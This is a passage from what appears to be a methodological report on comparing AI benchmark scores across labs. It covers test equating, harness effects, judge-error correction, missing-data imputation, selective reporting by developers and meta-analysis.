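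| Equal and high reliability | Both scores contain little random error, and about the same amount |
| Equity | A developer has nothing to gain by choosing one test over the other |
| Same link in every population | A conversion fitted on one developer's models also works for another's |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original |

Real tests rarely meet all of these, and Moses treats them as goals. Some experts also dispute the list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on an earlier version, calls equal reliability more a convenience than a requirement.

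Unequal reliability matters for safety tests because it gives developers a reason to prefer the noisier test. Suppose a regulator approves any model that resists at least 60% of attacks, and a model's true rate is 50%. The model would pass a test with 30 attacks by luck about 18% of the time, but it would almost never pass one with 500.

The condition that the link be the same in every population is the easiest to check with data. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) introduced measures of how much a link differs between groups, and warned that it may differ when two tests cannot be equated. For example, the link between the ACT and the SAT, two American admissions tests, differs for men and women. Moses attributes this largely to mathematics, which made up 25% of the ACT total score and 50% of the SAT total score. Models from different AI developers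 also have different strengths. Claude models did better than Epoch's index predicted on software repair and worse on identifying where photographs were taken, so a link between those two tests fitted on Claude models would give the wrong scores for Gemini models.

### When Congress asked for a single scale

In 1997 the US Congress asked whether one scale could link state and commercial school tests to each other and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of pupils. Opponents of a proposed national test had suggested that such links could make the new test unnecessary. The National Research Council concluded that a single scale was not feasible, and that linking fewer tests would not necessarily be feasible unless they were very similar.

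The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes a study from the early 1970s that linked eight reading tests by giving pairs of them to 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils. The links were reasonably accurate, but they differed between racial groups, and the tests had changed by the time the results came out. A later study linked North Carolina's mathematics test to NAEP well enough to predict statewide averages, but the link needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for individual pupils. A link between AI tests could likewise be accurate for the average progress of many models but wrong for the one model a regulator is asking about.

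Links can also stop working over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, probably because teachers had adapted their lessons to the state tests. If AI developers train models on material that resembles a popular benchmark, any link to that benchmark would become less accurate in the same way.

California considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to their own curriculum, and the state eventually used a single test. In AI evaluation, having one evaluator run everything solves the same problem.

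The National Research Council also says that linking tests with IRT requires all the questions to assess the same material. Capability tests come closer to meeting this condition than safety tests do, given the correlations in the earlier sections.

### Self-reported scores on a science test

The simplest way to check whether two labs' scores are comparable is to have both run the same test on the same models. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers.

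| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between Epoch's scores and the reported scores is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. The other seven reported scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, which could also be due to chance.

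The check could have missed moderate inflation. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a reported score would have to be off by about 4 to 6 points to differ significantly. The check also covered only models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results suggest that developers were not exaggerating their GPQA scores by much.

Two labs can get different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, though it couldn't identify which ones because developers often don't publish their prompts. Formatting alone can push a score below chance. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on this four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, because Epoch's software gives no points for an answer in the wrong format.

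Agreement on a multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of agreement on agent tests, where the harness does much more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that developers' own coding scores for Claude and Gemini models are consistently 2 to 4% higher than the best results with open-source harnesses. It attributes the gap to choices such as the prompt, the computing budget and how the harness picks among several attempts.

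### How much the harness matters

The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Part of such a gap may come from how well the harness connects to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

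Other gaps are partly noise, because an agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reran the same model in the same harness on a set of hard tasks. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did switching to another harness. An evaluator who runs each harness only once could easily mistake ordinary variation for a harness effect.

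*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had a small average effect when it ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between harnesses 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

Exceptions like Inkling are a bigger problem for comparison than the average effect. An analyst could correct for a harness that added five points to every model's score by subtracting five. But no single conversion works if the harness helps some models and hurts others, which is the failure that the population condition describes. Random-effects pooling, a method from meta-analysis, can allow for this variation in an average but can't remove it from one model's score. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of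 scientific work, compared four models in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that neither harness was consistently better.

How models rank on safe conduct may also depend on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses, using 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. Averaged over the models, the harnesses looked similar, with 87.3 to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model in a harness with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. The evidence that harness effects differ between models is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), and another model showed no detectable harness effect. A bank should still be wary of choosing a model based on tests in a harness it won't use.

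How much the harness changes model rankings also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how similarly models ranked across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from near zero to 0.58. The paper recommends running each model in several harnesses to evaluate the model itself. In a product evaluation, the product's harness is part of what the test should measure.

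### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separates the effect of a safety test's prompts from that of its scorer, which is the judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all based on AI providers' usage policies, and paired each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers. They applied the 25 combinations to 13 open models. Four were standard models trained to follow instructions, three were "abliterated" versions modified to stop them refusing, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, including some trained for finance or medicine.

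Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so differences between scorers can't come from random variation in the answers. The ForbiddenQuestions results show how large those differences can be.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | near 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing help without a refusal | about 45% |
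| HarmEval | Anything that raises ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labeled nearly everything unsafe on the other benchmarks' prompts too, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effects of scorers and prompts by holding the prompts fixed and changing the scorer, then doing the reverse. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. They call this only suggestive because the sample is small.

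Scores from JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with about 14 for the HarmEval and StrongREJECT scorers. Scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which were chosen partly for toxic wording, and least about answers to StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific facts.

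The rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-IT always finished among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models always finished among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, fine-tuned for finance, spanned nine places in the ranking of 13, and two other models fine-tuned for finance and medicine each spanned six.

This is probably because a model that refuses nearly everything, or helps with nearly everything, gets a similar result under any reasonable definition of harm. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose private information, or a refusal followed by a discussion of the topic. Fine-tuned models may give more of these answers. A simpler reason is that models with similar scores swap places easily, and a model at the top or bottom can move in only one direction.

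The crossed design also tests whether benchmarks measure the same construct. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harm, their privacy rankings should agree with each other more than either benchmark's privacy rankings agree with its rankings on other harms. Privacy failed badly, with an average correlation of 0.29 between benchmarks and 0.69 with other categories within a benchmark. Political campaigning and a combined category for hate, harassment and violence also failed by wide margins. Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly, including fraud at 0.84 against 0.81.

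The study covers small open models and some old judges, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems. But comparing two labs' unsafe rates still requires knowing which scorers each lab used.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If two labs agree on what counts as unsafe, they can correct for a judge that sometimes gets it wrong. This requires two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If θ is the true unsafe rate, the judge flags

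observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correct detections and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% flags 30% of a model's answers. The true rate is then

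(0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 120 (15%) of the 800 safe answers, for a total of 300.

This judge makes safe models look worse and very unsafe models look better. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would appear to have an unsafe rate of 15%, and one that always did would appear to have a rate of 90%. The two errors cancel at a true rate of 60%. The judge also shrinks every gap between models to three quarters of its true size, so two labs with different judges would report different gaps between the same two models.

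The correction adds uncertainty because the judge's error rates have to be estimated from a sample of answers labelled by people. With 1,000 test answers, the observed 30% has a margin of about ±3 points. If the error rates come from 100 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled unsafe ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 20% a margin of about ±8.5 points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, since most answers are safe. Labelling 170 safe and 30 unsafe answers instead would reduce it to about ±7.4 points. Lee and colleagues provide a procedure that uses a small pilot sample to find a good split.

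### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When the judge is poor, *J* is close to 0, and dividing by it turns small errors in the inputs into large errors in the result.

The more serious problem arises when a judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose models A and B both have a true unsafe rate of 20%, but the judge's specificity is 85% on A's answers and 75% on B's, perhaps because B discusses a harmful topic at length before refusing. The judge flags 30% of A's answers and 38% of B's. An analyst who measured the judge's error rates only on A and applied them to both models would correct A to 20% and B to 31%, widening a false gap of 8 points to about 11.

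*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a worse case in real data. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers. The table shows the estimated gap between the models, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
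| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The intervals for the raw scores and for the shared correction both excluded zero, so an analyst would have been confident that the weaker model was better. Using separate error rates avoided this, but the intervals were over 90 points wide. The safest check is to estimate *J* separately for each model. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a large enough difference that the models should not have shared error rates. But the check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the *J* values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into a gap of 6 to 9 points.

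Fiedler's questions have right answers, but the problem also affects safety tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites work in which judges overestimated attack success by a factor of three to four, depending on the model attacked.

The formula also can't resolve differences in definitions. When JailbreakBench's scorer flags 12% of answers and HarmEval's flags 35%, neither is necessarily wrong, because they measure different things. Labs can correct both to a common rate only if people label the answers by one agreed definition.

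### What evalstats adds

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package that corrects comparisons between models, prompts or other conditions when a language model did the grading. It uses prediction-powered inference, which needs human labels for a random sample of the answers in each condition:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on all answers − judge average on the sample)

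This method is CollabEval's correction with a judge's scores in place of predicted ones. It gives a poor judge less weight through a lower λ, as CollabEval does with poor predictions. Because every condition has its own labels, a judge can favour one condition without biasing the comparison. Fiedler found that the method got the direction of the gap right in the biology case but overestimated its size, putting it at about 14 points.

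Arawjo also shows that a judge can agree closely with human graders and still produce a false difference between groups. In one demonstration, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed substantially with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had slightly overrated one topic and underrated another, and with hundreds of essays even a small bias looks significant. After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples and found a false difference in 5% of them, the expected rate.

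Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The labelled answers must be separate from any used to tune the judge. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation with the human labels is at least 0.4. At that level, 30 human labels plus 1,000 judge scores are about as informative as 49 human labels alone.

Thirty random labels may be too few for a safety test with rare failures. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, a random sample of 30 will contain none more than half the time, and the evaluator then can't use it to estimate how many the judge misses. Lee and colleagues' formula lets the evaluator label a separate set with extra unsafe answers, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on that set as on the tested model's answers.

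### A practical test

An analyst who wants to put two labs' scores for a safety test in one column can check four things.

- Both labs have run some of the same models. A few are enough to reveal a large difference between the labs, but by Costa's estimate it takes many more to detect a small stretch in the scale.
- The labs used the same questions for those models, or at least share a large set of them, so that differences in difficulty can't pass for differences between models.
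- People have labelled a random sample of each model's answers by one definition of unsafe, and each judge's error rates are known and similar across models.
- A conversion fitted without one developer's models predicts that developer's scores about as well as everyone else's.

The last check matters most for a new model, because its developer may have trained it differently from every earlier model in the table. If the conversion fails that check, the analyst can still compare models within each lab's results, but the two labs' scores belong in separate columns.

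## What missing-data methods can and cannot repair

Putting two labs' scores in separate columns avoids false comparisons but leaves more cells empty. Medical and survey researchers have dealt with incomplete data for decades, and their methods can be applied to AI score tables. Each method assumes something about why the values are missing.

### Dropping incomplete models

The simplest method, complete-case analysis, drops every model with a missing result. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used it on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in a study of which underlying abilities explain the models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Of the 4,576 models, 181 (4.0%) lacked complete results. Kearns dropped them because the gaps showed no relationship to a model's size, publication date or overall performance.

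That decision was reasonable because the leaderboard ran every model itself and made each result permanent, so developers could not withdraw bad scores. The incomplete models were also too few to change the average much. If the other models averaged 50%, the average for all 4,576 would be between 48% and 52%, whatever the missing scores were.

Lee, Tilling and colleagues (2021) give medical researchers similar advice in *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies*. They say the choice of method makes little difference if fewer than 5% of records are incomplete.

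When more results are missing, the choice between dropping incomplete models and filling in their scores depends on the question. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether models that are better at hacking are also easier to jailbreak, and some developers hide high hacking scores. Dropping the models with hidden scores still gives the right relationship, as long as the decision to hide a score didn't depend on the jailbreak result among models with the same hacking score. Filling in the hidden scores would bias the estimate, because the usual methods would make them too low.

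Deletion works less well when readers care about individual models. A medical study can drop a patient and still estimate a drug's effect, but readers of a safety table learn nothing about a model that has been dropped. Most AI tables also have so many gaps that deletion would leave few models.

### Filling each gap once

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a small set of prompts can stand in for the full set, using 18 models and 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks. Of the 1,106,964 results, 47,521 (4.29%) were missing, partly because some model versions became unavailable. The researchers kept the models with missing results and imputed those results.

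The researchers trained a neural network on the results they had and used it to predict the missing ones. When they held out six models for testing, the network had no information about those models, so each gap was filled with that model's own average. They then treated the completed grid as the true results.

The missing 4.29% of results equals 77% of one model's full run. This hardly matters if the gaps are spread evenly, but if most of them belong to one withdrawn model, that model's "true" score is largely a prediction. Yao and colleagues found that with only 18 models, what the network had learned about each prompt was unstable, which is a reason to be cautious about its predictions too.

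The risk is limited here because the study compares ways of choosing prompts and doesn't rank the models. But Saha and colleagues were more careful when they tested their own prediction method, checking its predictions only against measured results and excluding scores that were naturally missing.

Filling in a missing result with a single value also hides the uncertainty about that result. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients*, a study of a spinal cord treatment, explains this problem for "last observation carried forward", which replaces a patient's missing result with their previous one. The AI equivalent would be to give a new model its predecessor's score. Treating the copied value as a measurement makes the standard error too small, and the estimate can also be badly biased.

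*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to fill in missing survey answers. In one set of results, intervals based only on the complete answers contained the true value 96% of the time. After Qwen3-30B-A3B filled the gaps, the intervals were about a fifth narrower, but the typical error was 60% larger, and the intervals contained the true value only 64% of the time. Giving the model ten example answers raised that rate to 85%.

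### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times. The analyst draws *m* plausible values from a statistical model's predictions, which gives *m* completed tables, and analyses each one as if it were real. The final estimate is the average of the *m* results. Its variance comes from a rule by Rubin, which SAS's *The MI Procedure* gives as

*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*

*W* is the average variance within the completed tables, the uncertainty that would remain even if the filled-in values were real. *B* is the variance between the *m* estimates, with a divisor of *m* − 1. The extra *B*/*m* term accounts for the limited number of draws.

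In an invented example, nobody has run a model on a hacking test with 285 questions. An analyst draws five plausible scores: 26, 30, 32, 35 and 37. Their mean is 32, and the variance between them is

*B* = (36 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 18.5

A measured score of 32% on 285 questions would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so *W* is 2.8², or 7.84. The total variance is

*T* = 7.84 + 1.2 × 18.5 = 30.04

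The standard error is the square root of this, or about 5.5 points. An analyst who entered 32 in the table as a measured result would be claiming a standard error of 2.8.

The difference matters if, for example, a safety policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 40%. With a standard error of 2.8, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 37%, so the model looks clearly below the threshold. With the correct standard error and an allowance for having only five draws, the interval runs from about 19% to 45%, which includes the threshold.

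More draws would barely help. Even an unlimited number with the same spread would reduce the standard error only to 5.1, because most of the uncertainty is about the missing score itself. Reducing that uncertainty requires better predictors or running the test.

The draws for a missing score must also vary as much as the true score plausibly could. The ten tables that BenchPress averages in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* don't count as ten draws, because they differ only in where the fitting started and can all give the same wrong score.

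### Using a developer's own score as a clue

Multiple imputation can use information that doesn't appear in the final analysis. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a survey of 33,798 adults in Zambia, about 32% of whom had no HIV test result. The survey also asked everyone about their most recent HIV test. Some analysts fill such gaps by copying people's own reports, much as compilers of tables of AI results copy developers' scores.

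Leacy and colleagues used people's self-reported HIV status to help predict missing test results, instead of treating the reports as results. Among people who took the survey's test, 97% of those who said they were HIV-positive tested positive, but so did 8.8% of those who said they were negative. Copying the reports would have counted people in that second group as negative. Adding the reports to the imputation model raised the estimated HIV prevalence from 17.5% to 18.1%.

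An analyst could likewise use a developer's own jailbreak score to predict what an independent evaluator would find. The analyst would need some models with both scores to learn how the two are related. Developers' bad results might be more reliable than their good ones, as with the HIV reports.

### Fitting a model without filling the gaps

Likelihood methods, such as IRT fits, leave missing cells empty, but like ordinary multiple imputation they assume that the scores are missing at random.

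Analysts can easily misapply this assumption to refusals. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as examples of gaps that are missing completely at random. The first two may qualify, but a refusal depends on the question and the model. If a model refuses hacking questions, for example, its results are missing on a topic that matters to a safety evaluator.

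The paper also simulates answers that are missing not at random, and there it does mention safety mechanisms. It deletes every wrong answer to some of the questions. A fitted model can partly handle this pattern because those questions, left with only correct answers, look extremely easy and have little influence on the estimated abilities, which come mainly from the other questions.

If only one developer hides its model's failures, a statistical fit to the combined results overestimates that model's ability. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 equally hard questions correctly, and its developer withholds 20 of the wrong answers. The reported results then show 50 correct answers out of 80, or 62.5%. The fit estimates how hard the questions are from the other models' full results, so it attributes this model's higher score to greater ability.

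### What developers leave out

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Among the private versions tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic labs.

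Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly due to chance. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

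Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, publishing the best of 27 identical models would raise the published score by about 21 points on average through luck alone. Real versions differ in quality, so the gain could be larger. But Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

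Llama 4 caused a second problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta entered a version tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the one it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If a table puts those scores in one row, the row describes a model that doesn't exist, and no imputation method would detect this because the row has no visible gaps.

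Evidence about safety reporting is less direct. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They rated how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

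Part of that difference comes from the choice of sources. The sample included outside studies because they had evaluated one of the seven subjects, but it included developers' reports whether or not they had. Changes in developers' reporting over time are more informative. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that such reporting was feasible.

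Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". If so, those figures are missing not at random. Others blamed a lack of staff or good tests, which would leave gaps whether the results were good or bad.

Developers may leave some gaps for safety reasons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with developers' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with that standard and found that some of the recommended information was missing from all of them. It suggests that developers may leave out example questions because the questions could reveal dangerous information.

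Developers also choose which tests to report, and they often report only a few. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for a sample of 56 benchmarks in recent releases and found only MMLU-Pro for GPT-5.4 and only MMLU for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Releases that included bias tests had at most two, one of which was always the accuracy score from the BBQ benchmark. Developers may have reported other tests outside the sample.

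*GardenBench* (2026) treats selective publication by developers as well documented. The evidence shows that it happens, but not how much worse the withheld safety results are than the published ones. An analyst correcting for it therefore has to try a range of assumptions about that difference.

### Shifting the imputed scores

Delta adjustment does this by making the imputed values worse by a chosen amount, δ, and repeating the analysis. For scores that are percentages or yes-or-no results, the analyst usually adds δ to the log-odds:

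ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = prediction under missing at random + δ

Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ. Leacy and colleagues added δ because people who know or suspect that they have HIV may be more likely to refuse a test.

| Assumption about the missing results | Estimated HIV prevalence |
|---|---|
| All negative | 11.7% |
| Left out of the analysis | 17.1% |
| Missing at random | 18.1% |
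| Odds of infection 2.5 times the prediction | 21.4% |
| Odds of infection 5 times the prediction | 24.9% |
| All positive | 43.5% |

They also multiplied the odds by five only for people who had said they were negative or had refused to disclose their last result, which gave an estimate of 21.3%. Someone analyzing AI evaluations could similarly shift the scores of only those developers who probably ran a test and did not report the result.

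The same method works on the invented hacking score of 32%, where a higher score means a more dangerous model.

| Odds of solving a task, compared with the prediction | Imputed score |
|---|---|
| Same | 32% |
| 1.42 times | 40% |
| 2 times | 48% |
| 5 times | 70% |

The score reaches the policy's 40% threshold when the odds are 1.42 times the predicted odds, a shift of eight points. This is called the tipping point. The analyst then has to judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

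*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide to gaps in patient questionnaires, gives an illustrative scale in which a conclusion is stable if the tipping point is more than about 1.25 standard deviations and unstable if it is less than about 0.6. If scores on the hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the eight-point tipping point is 0.4 standard deviations, so the conclusion that the model is below the threshold is unstable. The typical errors in predicting one safety test from another also suggest that it is unstable, because they exceeded eight points in the earlier examples, ranging from about 9 to 20.

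The hard part is choosing a range for δ. *Change of d-irection*, a paper on psychological meta-analysis, gives an example in which a suitable shift recovers the true effect, but outside such examples nobody knows the right shift. Leacy and colleagues based their range partly on a study in Malawi that followed people through several rounds of testing and recorded who refused.

AI evaluators could collect similar evidence by running tests that a developer left out and comparing the results with the predictions. CAISI has run some of those tests on GLM-5.2. With enough cases, an analyst could estimate how much worse unreported results tend to be than predicted.

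### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a δ can calculate the best and worst possible results. In the HIV survey, these bounds are 31.8 points apart because 31.8% of people have no result. In general, if a share *f* of the results is missing, the bounds on the average are 100 × *f* points apart.

This makes bounds useful for tests that nearly finished. Suppose a model attempts 270 of the 285 hacking tasks before the software crashes, and solves 90. Its full score must be between 31.6% (90/285) and 36.8% (105/285). Both are below the 40% threshold, so the analyst can make that decision without assuming anything about the missing tasks.

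If nobody has run the test, the bounds on the score are 0% and 100%. These bounds can still show whether a broader conclusion depends on the missing score. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the two models without AgentHarm scores.

### Rules that reward silence

A rule for filling gaps also affects what developers choose to publish. In this invented example, two models each scored 80 and 70 on two safety tests, where higher is safer, and neither has a published score on a third. Model A's developer ran the third test, got 30 and hid it. Nobody ran it on Model B, which would have scored 60. The true averages are 60 for A and 70 for B.

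| Rule for the third score | Average shown for both | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 75 | +15 | +5 |
| Enter the column average of 45 | 65 | +5 | −5 |
| Enter a prediction of 50 | 66.7 | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Enter zero | 50 | −10 | −20 |

Ignoring the gap rewards A's developer most. When gaps are ignored, a developer gains by hiding any score below its model's average on the other tests. Filling the gap with a prediction reduces the reward but doesn't remove it, since a developer still gains by hiding any score below the prediction. If many developers do so, the published scores will skew high, and a method that learns from them will predict scores that are too high.

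Entering zero for a missing result penalizes developers who withhold scores, so A's developer would do better to publish the 30. (On a test of dangerous capability, the equivalent is to enter 100%.) But B also loses 20 points for a test that nobody ran. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly study models from the US, followed by China, so this penalty would affect less popular models most.

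No single rule can be fair to both models, because their rows look identical. The table would need to record why each score is missing. The checklist in Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards* includes explaining any reporting field left blank. If the recorded reasons were reliable, an analyst could use bounds for a crashed run, a wide imputed interval for a test nobody ran, and a harsh value for a result the developer withheld.

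But a developer that hides a bad result may not give the true reason, so it also helps to have developers make commitments before they know their scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that they announce in advance what kinds of results would signal a substantial increase in risk. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

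The OpenLLM Leaderboard made its results permanent, but only for models that somebody submitted. Its testing software was public, so a developer could run the tests privately and submit a model only if it did well. A model that is never submitted leaves no empty cell for an analyst to notice.

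## What meta-analysis can and cannot pool

Several labs sometimes measure the same thing and get different answers. Medical researchers face this problem when trials of one drug disagree. They use meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, usually as a weighted average. The standard guide is the handbook of Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) begin the handbook's chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* with a section called "Do not start here!" They warn that the results can be very misleading if reviewers haven't first thought about which studies belong together.

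### Three labs and one model

Suppose three labs attack the same model with jailbreak prompts and report success rates of 10%, 20% and 45%, each with a standard error of 3 points. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that the labs are estimating one true rate and differ only by chance. It weights each result *y* by 1/SE², so precise results count for more:

pooled rate = Σ(*y* / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

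The weights here are equal, so the pooled rate is the plain average, 25%. Its standard error is 3/√3, or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 28%, a range that includes none of the labs' reported rates.

A statistic called *Q* tests whether chance could explain the disagreement. It adds up the squared distances from the pooled rate, measured in standard errors:

*Q* = (15² + 5² + 20²) / 3² = 650/9 ≈ 72

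If the labs' results differed only by chance, *Q* would average 2, one less than the number of labs. *I*² is the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain, (72 − 2)/72, or about 97%. The third measure, τ², is the estimated variance of the true rates across labs. When the standard errors are equal, τ² is the variance of the three results minus the part due to chance, 325 − 9 = 316, so τ is about 18 points.

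A random-effects meta-analysis allows each lab to have its own true rate and estimates the average of those rates. It adds τ² to each lab's variance, which raises the pooled standard error to √(325/3), or about 10 points. The average is still 25%, but its 95% interval now runs from about 5% to 45%.

That interval is only for the average. A prediction interval estimates where the true rate at another, similar lab would fall:

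*M* ± *t* √(τ² + SE(*M*)²)

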